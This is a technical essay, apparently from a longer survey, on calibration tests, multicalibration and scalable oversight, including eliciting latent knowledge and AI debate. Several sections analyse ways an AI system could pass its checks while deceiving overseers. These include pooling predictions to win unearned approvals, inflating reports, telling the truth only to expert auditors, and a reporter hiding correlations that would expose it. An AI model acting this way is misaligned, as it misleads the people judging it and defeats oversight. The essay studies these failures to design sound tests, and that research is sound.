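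In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested conversation calibration on language models, without human participants. Two agents each saw half the cells of a small maze and took turns giving probabilities for the next move. For three of the four models tested, giving probabilities worked no better than naming a move. Shi and colleagues then trained a small network to correct each message based on that message and the previous one. After four rounds, the corrections at least doubled the average share of mazes solved compared with uncorrected probabilities.

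The correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The correction did about as well for GPT-5.4-nano as a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal odds on down and right, and slightly better for GPT-5.

### Averages, small groups and new populations

Every guarantee in this section is about an average over some population, so none covers an individual decision, as Zhao and colleagues warn about their own. Like the tests, the guarantees also weaken on small groups. The pacemaker team's test has B = 9, so with a tolerance of 0.01, the team's average loss is within 0.09 of the predicted loss. For an engineer who reviews only the 2% of changes that affect one component, the guarantee limits this gap to 0.09/0.02 = 4.5 per change, far more than the predicted loss.

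The population can also change after training. Suppose some kinds of case become more common and others rarer, but the true probability for each case stays the same. Let w(i) be the frequency of case i in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. For any test c,

E_new[c(i) · (y − p(i))] = E_old[w(i) · c(i) · (y − p(i))].

The bias on c in the new population is therefore the bias on w · c in the old one. For example, suppose people over 80 make up 10% of patients at the hospital where a predictor was trained and 40% at another. Then w is 4 for these patients and 2/3 for everyone else. If the predictor passes c restricted to each age group with tolerance γ, its bias on c at the new hospital is at most 4γ + (2/3)γ, or about 4.7γ. Nobody needs to know the new hospital's age distribution in advance. Ye and Li prove more general results of this kind for multicalibration boosting.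 They find that the protection depends on how well the functions learned during boosting can represent w.

If no combination of tests in the class can represent the shift, the predictor may fail completely. In the hidden halves example, a new population might contain only cases with outcome 0. The constant prediction 1/2 would then be wrong by 1/2 on average, and a judge who approved everything because false rejections were worse than false approvals would be wrong every time. No efficient test on the old records could have revealed this danger. The formula also doesn't apply if the true probabilities themselves change, for example because of a new treatment. An adversary who can choose the cases may also cause a shift deliberately by looking for those on which the predictor is wrong, as an AI system in a debate might when it chooses subclaims.

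## Can a system pass the tests without being honest?

Honesty in the everyday sense depends on whether speakers say what they believe. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system *honest* if it states only what it believes, *truthful* if it states only what is true, and *undeluded* if it believes only what is true. Outcome indistinguishability, the test-based definition of honesty, doesn't involve beliefs.

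A system can have either kind of honesty without the other. Suppose a doctor sincerely gives every patient in a group a 70% chance of survival, but only 40% survive. The doctor is honest but fails the simplest test for that group. In the example of the hidden halves, suppose a system has much more computing power than any checker and knows which half each case belongs to. If it reports 1/2 every time, it passes every test of its predictions, although it is certain of every outcome.

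A defender of the test-based notion can reply that sincerity is hard to check. Evans and colleagues say it is unclear what beliefs, if any, we could ascribe to current AI systems. They add that a developer could evade an honesty standard by building a system too opaque for anyone to identify its beliefs. They also describe *strategic delusion*, in which training that rewards both honesty and some falsehood produces a system that believes the falsehood. Such a system is honest by the belief-based definition, but comparing its statements with outcomes could still reveal the falsehood.

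Evans and colleagues recommend that AI systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Outcome indistinguishability is similar, because a predictor fails only if some checker of limited size can detect its errors.

### Passing without knowledge

Forecasters can pass many tests without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) surveys the research that followed. The forecaster needs the randomness because an adversary who controlled the weather and could predict each forecast could make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage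 points.

Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to any test that ends after a fixed number of days and is likely to pass a truthful forecaster. If a forecaster who knows and reports the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then some forecaster who knows nothing about them also passes at least 95% of the time on every sequence.

Suppose a test must pass truthful forecasters at least 95% of the time. If the test lasts one day, it can't reject a forecast of 30% when it rains, because it would then reject a truthful forecaster 30% of the time. For the same reason, it can't reject a forecast of 50% whether or not it rains, so anyone can pass by saying 50%. For longer tests, the proof uses a game in which Nature picks a random process and the forecaster wins by passing. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could win at least 95% of the time by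 telling the truth. Nature gains nothing by choosing among processes at random, since a random mixture of processes is itself a process with its own true probabilities. The minimax theorem then gives the forecaster one randomised strategy that does as well against every process. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because a random choice among tests that accept the truth is another such test.

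These results are a problem for anyone who wants to find out whether an expert knows anything. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a tester, Alice, who offers an expert, Bob, a reward for a theory and a penalty if her test rejects it. Suppose Bob values the reward at 10 and the penalty at −100, and the test rejects the truth 5% of the time. An informed Bob expects to gain 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, so he accepts the offer. An ignorant Bob can expect at least as much, so he accepts it too.

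Defenders can point out that the ignorant forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. A predictor that estimates five-year survival for thousands of patients at once gets no such feedback, so it can't be multicalibrated for two groups with survival rates of 80% and 40% unless it has learned something about those rates beforehand. Many judges also care more about whether the forecasts are useful than about what the forecaster knows. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, prove that always taking the best action for a calibrated forecast does at least as well in the long run as any single fixed action, whoever made the forecasts.

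### Tests that ignorance cannot pass

Some tests resist manipulation. Olszewski and Sandroni require Bob to hand over a complete theory at the start, including what he would forecast after every possible sequence of outcomes. Their test rejects a theory only on a set of sequences to which the theory assigns probability zero, so it almost never rejects a true theory. But these sets are so widely spread that whatever random method an ignorant Bob uses to choose his theory, there are sequences on which he is certain to fail. A complete theory gives Alice the answer to every possible query, much as query access does for a checker.

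The protection is limited, because the sequences on which Bob fails may be very unlikely. For any finite list of processes that Alice considers plausible, Bob can choose theories at random so that he would probably pass under each of them. Another option is to assume that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test that accepts the truth under this assumption. The test uses only the forecasts Bob actually makes, and an ignorant Bob can't be sure of passing it.

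Limits on computing power give more practical protection. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a fast test that treats the record of outcomes as a coded message. The test rejects a forecaster only if the message is a number followed by its correct prime factors and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave those factors a probability below 5%. It therefore rejects a truthful forecaster less than 5% of the time. But an ignorant forecaster can pass on every possible record only by giving the correct factors of every number a probability of at least 5%. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing about 20 guesses from the forecasts and checking each by multiplication, so such a forecaster would probably need an impractical amount of computing power.

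Fortnow and Vohra also prove that for any limit on a forecaster's running time, there is a somewhat slower test and a process on which every forecaster within the limit eventually fails it. Sandroni's ignorant forecaster therefore needs more computing power than the tester.

### A pass mark or a rate to match

In Sandroni's theorem, a yes from the test means that the forecaster did well, and a truthful forecaster almost always gets one. Dwork and colleagues point out that a yes from a checker doesn't mean the predictor did well. The checker has to output yes as often on outcomes drawn from the predictor's forecasts as on real outcomes, so a predictor can fail by getting too many yeses.

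For example, suppose a checker estimates the rate of good outcomes in each of two groups from a large file, and outputs no with probability equal to the difference between the rates. If the real rates are 0.9 and 0.4, it outputs yes half the time on real files. If the outcomes are instead drawn from a predictor that assigns 0.65 to everyone, it outputs yes almost every time, and this gap exposes the predictor. The checker would be useless as a test with a pass mark, because it would often fail truthful forecasters.

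An ignorant forecaster in Sandroni's theorem only has to do as well as a truthful forecaster would under the process that makes the test hardest to pass, while a predictor has to match the actual Nature. Ignorant forecasters can still pass some tests, though. Checkers that see one case and its prediction amount to a collection of calibration tests, and online multicalibration algorithms can pass a limited collection of these without prior knowledge.

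### Withholding what one knows

A well-informed system can also pass while withholding most of its information. Suppose it reviews 100 projects and can identify the 40 that are sound. A judge approves every project that the system gives at least a 0.5 chance of being sound, and the system benefits from each approval. If it reports 1 for the sound projects and 0 for the others, it gets 40 approvals. If it instead reports 0.5 for the 40 sound projects and 40 unsound ones, and 0 for the other 20, its predictions are still calibrated and it gets 80 approvals. No calibrated predictor could get more, because at least half of the approved projects must be sound.

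| Predictions | Approvals | Judge's mistakes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if sound, 0 if not | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for 80 projects, 0 for 20 | 80 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 for every project | 0 | 40 | 0.24 |

All three sets of predictions are calibrated. A system that knew only the overall rate might report the last set. With the withholding system, the judge makes 40 mistakes, as many as if the judge had rejected everything without looking at the predictions.

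Whether the system is lying depends on how we read "0.5". The prediction is false as a statement of what the system believes about a particular project, but true as a statement that half of the projects with this prediction are sound. The main standard that Evans and colleagues propose forbids only false statements and lets a system stay silent, but they also describe a broader one that forbids using true statements to mislead.

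A checker that recognises 20 of the pooled unsound projects exposes these predictions. The system's average prediction for those 20 is 0.5, but none is sound, so the bias is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The system can adapt by reporting 0 for those 20 and pooling the sound projects with the 40 unsound ones that the checker doesn't recognise, which again gets it 80 approvals. The number of approvals falls only if the checkers recognise more than 20 unsound projects. If they recognise 50, the system can pool only the remaining ten with the sound projects, and it gets 50 approvals.

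In that case the judge makes ten mistakes, the same number as a judge who used the checkers' knowledge directly by rejecting the 50 recognised projects and approving the rest. This is a good defence of multicalibration, and it follows from the omniprediction guarantee. The system can withhold only what the checkers could not have found, but the guarantee doesn't require it to share any of that additional knowledge with the judge.

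### Persuasion with calibrated forecasts

Economists study similar behaviour in models of *Bayesian persuasion*, where a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal and a receiver responds rationally. Jain and Perchet replace the commitment with a calibration test. An expert makes a forecast each day, and the decision-maker trusts it as long as past forecasts are well enough calibrated. If the penalty for failing the test is high enough, an expert who knows the true probabilities can earn exactly as much in the long run as a sender who could commit. The result assumes that the statistical behaviour of the process being forecast is stable over time.

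They also show that the test permits the expert to mix days with different true probabilities and announce the average of each mixture. If the true chance of rain is 80% on half the days and 20% on the others, the expert can announce 60% and 40% instead. The true chance is then 80% on two-thirds of the days with a 60% forecast and 20% on the other third. The expert can't announce 100% and 0%, because calibration allows forecasts to be vaguer than the truth but not sharper. A financial website that earns more when users spend longer on its pages might choose vaguer forecasts, because uncertain users keep looking for information.

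A system gains more from this strategy when it knows more. In the projects example, a system that knows only the overall rate can report 0.4 for every project, which wins no approvals, while an informed system wins 80.

A system can also exploit any tolerance for calibration error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out how a self-interested predictor would do this. When its benefit depends only on the prediction, the best predictor for its purposes overstates high true rates, understates low ones, and is calibrated in between. In the example, allowing an expected calibration error of 0.05 lets the system win ten more approvals. It predicts 0.5 for ten more unsound projects, so 40 of the 90 projects with that prediction are sound, and the error is 0.9 × (0.5 − 40/90) = 0.05.

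A sender can still choose predictions in its own interest when calibration is tested only as far as decisions require. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds the decision-calibrated predictor the sender likes best. Receivers who trust this predictor still have low regret, meaning they could not have gained much by consistently replacing one action with another.

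Other ways of deciding whom to trust may be no safer. Jain and Perchet also consider a decision-maker who ignores calibration and favours whichever actions have worked best so far. An informed expert can do at least as well against this decision-maker as against one who tests calibration, and sometimes better.

### Paying for candour

A proper loss does distinguish withholding from full disclosure. In the example, the average squared error is 0.20 for the withholding system and 0 for the candid one. In general, when a system groups cases and reports only each group's average probability, its expected squared error rises by the average variance of the true probabilities within the groups. A system whose only objective is to minimise a proper loss will therefore disclose all the information it has.

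The judge can't set a pass mark for the loss, because the judge can't tell how much of the 0.20 is due to Nature's randomness. The judge can only use the loss as an incentive, which has to compete with whatever else the system gains from its report.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses this conflict and includes the oversight of AI systems among its applications. Suppose a system receives a penalty of (r − y)² for reporting r when the outcome is y, and gains g if the judge approves. Reporting r when it believes the probability is p adds (r − p)² to its expected penalty. If the judge approves any report of at least 0.5, a system that knows a project is unsound adds 0.25 to its penalty by reporting 0.5, so it will misreport whenever g is greater than 0.25. The paper shows that a judge who wants to approve exactly the right projects has to use a rule that gives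 the system a reason to misreport in some cases.

They also show that the judge can allow for the misreporting. If approval is worth 0.04 to the system, the judge can set the bar at 0.7. A system that believes the chance of success is 0.5 would lose 0.2² = 0.04 by reporting 0.7, which equals the value of approval. One that believes 0.45 would lose 0.0625, so it tells the truth and the judge rejects the project. Systems with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.7 report 0.7, and those with higher beliefs tell the truth. The judge therefore approves exactly the projects that the system believes have at least a 50% chance, even though some reports are inflated. The judge needs to know how much the system values approval relative to accuracy, and the method works only if approval is worth at most 0.25, the penalty for reporting 1 when the belief is 0.5.

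### Error measures that reward misreporting

A calibration measure can penalise a forecaster for reporting true probabilities, because judges measure calibration on finite samples. Suppose 10,000 patients have different true probabilities of an outcome, spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A truthful predictor assigns every patient a different number, so each predicted value is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the measured expected calibration error averages about 0.48. A predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone has an average error of about 0.004.

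Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that smooth calibration error and several other common measures have a similar flaw. Replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. They call a measure *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value, and they propose a truthful one. For each threshold between 0 and 1, it divides the cases into those with predictions below the threshold and those at or above it. It adds up the errors p(i) − y in each part and squares each total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of cases, and averages the result over all thresholds.

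This works because the expected square for one part equals the squared difference between the total of its predictions and the total of its true probabilities, plus the variance of its total outcome. When outcomes are independent, their variances add up, so the two parts together contribute the same variance however the predictions divide the cases. Only the squared differences depend on the predictions, and these are zero for a truthful predictor. The usual squared measure instead divides each part's square by the number of cases in it, so the contribution from chance depends on the number of parts, and a forecaster can reduce it by using fewer distinct predictions.

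This measure removes the reward for misreporting but barely penalises withholding. On a random sample of n projects like those in the example, the withholding system has an expected error of 0.2/n, or 0.002 for 100 projects, compared with 0 for the candid system. Because the withholding system is calibrated, its penalty under any sound calibration measure should approach zero as the sample grows.

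A daily forecaster can also cheat by giving false forecasts on later days to offset earlier errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with days in blocks of three. The first day's weather is a fair coin flip, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. A truthful forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 1,000 blocks, the number of wet days among those with a 50% forecast will typically differ from 500 by about 13. A dishonest forecaster can avoid this error by saying 50% again on the second day if the first was wet, or on the third day if the first was dry. Exactly half of the days with a 50% forecast are then wet, so the calibration error is zero, but the average squared error doubles from 1/12 to 1/6.

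Haghtalab and colleagues make this trick much less useful by measuring the smooth calibration error on random subsets of the days and averaging the results. The forecaster then no longer knows which past errors need cancelling, and truthful forecasts have an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no calibration measure for daily forecasts can be perfectly truthful if it also separates calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. Their example for measures that ignore the order of the days has 50 days with a 50% chance of rain, followed by 50 days that are certain to be wet. If the first 50 days are all dry, a forecaster who keeps saying 50% has a perfect record, while one who honestly switches to 100% for the last 50 looks badly miscalibrated. The chance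 of 50 dry days in a row is only about 1 in 10^15. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues also construct measures for which the advantage of misreporting shrinks almost exponentially with the number of days.

Truthfulness is easy to lose when a measure combines or summarises predictions. *U-calibration* compares the forecaster with the best constant forecast under each bounded proper loss and takes the worst result. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) notes that U-calibration is not truthful, although each of those losses is. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that, with more than two possible answers, a truthful measure stops being truthful when it is applied only to the stated confidence.

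### Who chooses the tests and the descriptions?

All of these results depend on what the checkers can compute and what they know about each case. Gopalan and Hu note that the available data and computing resources limit which groups a predictor can be tested on. Someone with an interest in the outcome may also limit what the checkers see. In the projects example, suppose an engineering report would identify 50 of the 60 unsound projects. If the developer writes the descriptions and leaves out the report, the system can win 80 approvals instead of 50, and no checker that sees only the descriptions can detect the problem, however much computing power it has.

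Evans and colleagues warn that an AI system could lie to the people who know least about a topic and tell the truth to those who would notice a lie. An audit by experts would then reveal little about what the system tells everyone else. The audit could detect this only if the description of each case included who was asking.

Defenders can reply that the definition at least makes these choices explicit, so people can debate and improve them. A belief-based standard also requires a choice, because someone has to decide what counts as evidence of a system's beliefs.

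More powerful checkers can find patterns in the existing descriptions, but they can't supply missing facts. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome is detailed enough to identify almost anyone but doesn't determine whether that person will repay a loan. A person can sometimes add better information easily, as when a doctor orders another scan. A predictor that passed before may fail once this information is added, and the developer can resume the audit-and-update procedure from the existing predictor.

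Dwork and colleagues show that the total number of updates has a fixed limit, however often the descriptions improve, as long as the population and the process that produces the outcomes don't change.

Access to the system's code could expose withheld knowledge in another way. If part of the code works out which projects are sound, a checker with enough computing power could run that part and compare its answers with the outcomes. This would work even if the checker had no practical way to tell the projects apart using only their descriptions. But the checker would first have to find the right part, which may be very difficult in a large neural network.

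## What if nobody can observe the true answer?

Every method described so far needs real outcomes to correct, score or test predictions. A hospital can get these outcomes by waiting five years, but some outcomes are never observed. If a change to a program is too complex for anyone to read in full, people may never find out whether it is correct, yet they most need a reliable estimate for such changes.

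Developers usually substitute a person's verdict. Let y be 1 if a change is correct, and let z be 1 if a reviewer approves it. For any test c,

E[c · (y − p)] = E[c · (z − p)] + E[c · (y − z)].

Training on verdicts makes the first term on the right small. The second term is the reviewers' error on that test, which training doesn't change. Suppose 30% of changes are long, and reviewers approve 90% of the long ones although only 60% are correct. A predictor that is perfectly multicalibrated for the verdicts predicts 0.9 on average for long changes, so its bias relative to the truth is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.09. A predictor that gave them the correct 0.6 would fail an audit against the verdicts. More powerful checkers don't help, because they force the predictor to match the reviewers' mistakes in finer detail.

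### Reporting the truth or predicting the verdict

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system predicts the video accurately in either case, so it seems to contain the information about which has happened. The challenge is to train an additional part, called a *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

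People can label only the videos they understand. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, answers from the system's own model of events. Another, the *human simulator*, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If all the labels are correct, both reporters have the same training loss. If some are mistaken, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes.

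Checkers can't tell the two reporters apart as long as both give the same predictions on every labelled case. Asking them about harder videos would show that they disagree, but not which one is right.

One remedy is to create cases with known answers. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool onlookers, and then label the result truthfully. A reporter that predicts the onlookers' conclusions would do badly on these cases. But Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that a reporter could still do well on them by drawing the best possible conclusions from human concepts. It would fail only when the system tampers with the camera in a way that exploits facts people don't know, such as an undiscovered quirk of transistors.

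Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this result. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If the evaluators' mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that is fully optimised for their feedback will predict their evaluations instead of answering honestly. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such a system. This second result assumes that the training method does not favour any system over others that do equally well in training. It therefore does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings, or that favour honest systems for some other reason.

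*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes one attempt to handle this case. A language model is trained under oversight of varying quality and told how good the oversight is, so that it can later be asked for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model extrapolates to an evaluator who knows the truth, rather than just to a more careful person.

### Labels with known error rates

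Mistakes in labels do much less harm if they are random and we know how common they are. Suppose each label flips with probability η, whatever the case. If the true rate in a group is q, the observed rate is

(1 − η) · q + η · (1 − q) = η + (1 − 2η) · q.

With η = 0.1, an observed rate of 0.74 means a true rate of (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8. The same correction replaces each label z with (z − 0.1)/0.8, which turns 1 into 1.125 and 0 into −0.125. The corrected labels have the right average on every group, so the audit-and-update procedure can use them in place of real outcomes. The correction requires more data because it also magnifies chance variation. Estimating a rate near 1/2 takes about 1.6 times as many labels if 10% of them flip, and 25 times as many if 40% do.

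Similar corrections can work when no case has an ordinary label. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) derives them for three kinds of incomplete data.

- **Confirmed positives and unlabelled cases.** Let the outcome now be 1 if a change is faulty. Suppose 20% of all changes are faulty, and 60% of a random sample of faulty ones are long. Changes that are both long and faulty then make up 12% of the total. If 30% of all changes are long and the predictor gives them 0.25 on average, its bias on long changes is 0.12 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.045.
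- **Two unlabelled collections with different known rates.** Suppose 20% of one team's changes are faulty and 60% of another's, while 50% of the first team's changes are short and 30% of the second's. If faulty changes are equally likely to be short in both teams, and so are sound ones, two equations show that 60% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones are short. So only 4% of the first team's short changes are faulty, though nobody has labelled any of them.
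- **Positives with confidences.** Each confirmed positive comes with the exact probability that a case like it is positive. This is a strong assumption, since these probabilities are what a predictor is supposed to estimate.

Their correction algorithm is a version of audit-and-update that uses these reconstructed biases. It needs about ε⁻⁴ records from each source, the same rate as comparable methods that have full labels.

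Futami and Ishida tested the approach on data with full labels, so they could compare the reconstructed errors with the real ones. They used six kinds of model on four tables of data about income, credit, mortgages and medical care. Estimates from the first two kinds of data were mostly close to the real errors. Estimates from confidences were sometimes less accurate, probably because the confidences came from a separately trained model and reflected its errors. Incomplete labels could also improve the calibration of models trained on full labels, including a larger image classifier and a text classifier. Platt scaling, adapted to the same labels, again performed well by comparison.

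The corrections depend on knowing the overall rates. If 30% of the changes in the first example were faulty instead of 20%, the real bias would be 0.105, more than twice the estimate. The confirmed positives must also be typical. If users discover faults mainly in long changes, the method will overestimate how dangerous long changes are.

### Errors that nobody has measured

Without such knowledge, we can't infer the truth from the verdicts. An approval rate of 74% could mean that 80% of changes are correct and 10% of verdicts flip at random. It could also mean that 74% of changes are correct and reviewers are always right, or that half of the changes are correct and reviewers approve all of those along with 48% of the others. Collecting more verdicts would not show which is the case.

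Knowing only the overall error rate isn't enough either. Suppose 10% of changes contain a subtle flaw, reviewers approve all of these, and every other verdict is right. The error rate is 10%, as before. For the flawed changes, the correction raises the approval rate from 1 to 1.125, when the true rate is 0. For a group of other changes, it raises the approval rate from 0.8, which was correct, to 0.875.

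Experts could investigate a random sample of changes thoroughly enough to learn the truth. This would supply real outcomes, but perhaps too few to test small groups, and only for changes that someone can investigate.

An error rate measured this way may also stop applying once a system is optimised for approval. Suppose 2% of possible changes have a flaw that reviewers never notice, and reviewers find these changes slightly better than all the others. A system that generates 100 candidates and submits the one most likely to be approved will submit a flawed one about 87% of the time. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Second opinions from other AI systems may not help much, because systems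 with shared weights, data and training methods tend to make the same mistakes.

### Consistency between related answers

We can detect some errors without knowing any outcomes. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, at least one of those numbers is off by five percentage points or more, because they should add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten checks of this kind. One requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability that both happen.

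Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A trader who changes a forecast earns the logarithm of the new probability of what happens, minus the logarithm of the old one. In the example, changing the forecasts to about 45% and 55% earns about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. They count any set of forecasts that allows a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 as a failure. The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but they allow a profit of almost 0.06.

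The study tested eight language models from 2024 on questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. The outcomes were known but came after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare the models' consistency with their accuracy. On the website questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks that compared its forecasts for an event and its opposite.

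More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation between inconsistency and average squared error was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for the check on conditional probabilities, but 0.60 and −0.36 for the check on opposites. Part of the relationship arises because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on the academic test MMLU also correlated with the same forecasting errors, at 0.55 and 0.38.

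Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues used a program to query GPT-4o-mini on related questions and adjust its forecasts to remove the trader's profit. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks. A forecaster that gives every question a 50% chance passes seven of the ten checks, including the one on opposites.

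If forecasts are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, but consistency shows only that they could all be right. Forecasts of 90% for a claim and 10% for its negation are consistent, and so are forecasts of 10% and 90%. A human simulator could pass every consistency check by answering from a coherent but mistaken view of the world.

More elaborate checks might still catch the human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine that a certain pattern of memory access gives the vault system a 49% chance of successfully tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of really stopping the thief. People notice the pattern but not its significance, and consider both events equally unlikely. With this pattern, the camera shows a safe diamond about half the time. To explain these videos, the human simulator reports tampering in 25% of all cases and a safe diamond in 25%. It reports both together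 in only 0.5%, although independent events with these rates would coincide in about 6%. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in 0.5%, as expected for independent events.

Penalising the strange correlation would favour the direct translator. But a reporter could start from the human simulator's answers, look for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjust the answers to hide them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that this could take less computation than translating the system's knowledge directly.

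### Estimates with unpredictable errors

Some quantities have a definite value that would take too much computation to find. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask what would make an estimate of such a quantity good. A *heuristic estimator* is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on those arguments.

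One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the natural estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and after proofs for all twenty digits it reaches the correct value, 78.

An estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Before it receives the proof about √101, its estimate of its next estimate should also be 90. If it were 92, the estimator should have given 92 already. A related condition requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between its error and any estimate based on arguments it has already used.

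Multiaccuracy also requires errors to be uncorrelated with a collection of tests, but it measures the correlation over a population with real outcomes. A heuristic estimator produces its own estimate of the correlation, so nobody needs to know the right answer. This also makes the condition easier to cheat, because an estimator could detect questions about its own output and return whatever number the condition requires.

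Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also try an objective version, which is multiaccuracy with mathematical expressions as the cases. For an expression Y drawn from some distribution, an estimate f(Y) and a test X, it requires

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0.

They find several obstacles. An obvious way to satisfy the condition for two existing estimates is to combine them by linear regression, but this requires knowing their correlation. For one simple family of estimates, computing this correlation is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Regression can also give absurd results. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is a sum of products of its entries, so it can't be negative if none of the entries are negative. But combining three reasonable estimates of the permanent by regression gives a negative number for some tables that are all zeros except for a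 single 1.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues consider the choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation. A particular sum of digits belongs to many families of expressions, and the errors may average to zero over one family but not another. Dawid's insurer had the same difficulty deciding which people to compare Sam with. The researchers conclude that the objective version is not an adequate substitute, and they have not found a condition that satisfies them.

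### When the judge is wrong in unknown places

AI debate may produce better verdicts on hard questions, but it still relies on a person's answers to simpler ones. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a way to tolerate some systematic errors in those answers. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but doesn't require anyone to know which ones.

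In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may pick up to a fraction ε of the questions and change the person's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such change.

Suppose ε is 1% and Alice claims that most of a program's 10,000 functions handle errors properly. If people can judge one function at a time and find that 70% do, Bob can change this figure by only one percentage point. But if she claims that the login function is secure, and this depends on a few questions about that function, Bob can replace all the relevant answers. A commenter on the proposal similarly objects that Bob may be able to defeat arguments about any specific case because so few of the questions are relevant to it. If Bob's computing power is limited, he can choose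 only sets of questions that an efficient computation can pick out, much like the groups in multicalibration. Irving expects that some guarantee would still hold after this change, but is not confident.

The fraction ε also depends on which questions we count. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally get, while the debaters learn to ask strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. We could instead count the questions that trained debaters ask, but then we would have to assume that people are usually right about those.

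Choosing ε is difficult for the same reason, since there may be no correct answers to measure people's errors against. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal is to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and use their answers as a standard. Another is to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the method can tolerate, but not how much error people make.

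*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarizes a protocol in which Alice divides a claim into subclaims and Bob assigns them probabilities. Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges in a comment, asking what happens if people always find positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding ones improbable. For example, a person might give a 70% chance both to "the new version is faster" and to "the old version is at least as fast". If Bob also gives each claim 70%, Alice can show that he is inconsistent. If his probabilities add up to 100%, she can show that he disagrees with the person. Since Alice chooses the subclaims, she can look for ones that put Bob in this position.

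Irving replied by dividing the problem into two requirements. First, a hypothetical full version of the debate, which follows every branch of the argument and consults people at the end of each one, has to be safe even with small disturbances. Second, training has to produce a debate that gives nearly the same result as the full version. Biased people can make the full version unsafe, whatever happens in training. Irving called this a big issue and suggested that protocols that tolerate certain kinds of systematic error could solve part of it.

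## How does AI debate use indistinguishability?

AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is a way of training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check by themselves. Two systems argue about an answer, a person judges one small part of the argument, and the verdict determines the systems' rewards. Even if people always judge the small parts correctly, an argument can contain a mistake that both debaters can detect but neither can locate with limited computing power. Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to solve this problem. One debater gives probabilities, and the other acts as the checker that tries to tell those probabilities apart from the truth.

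### Mistakes that neither debater can find

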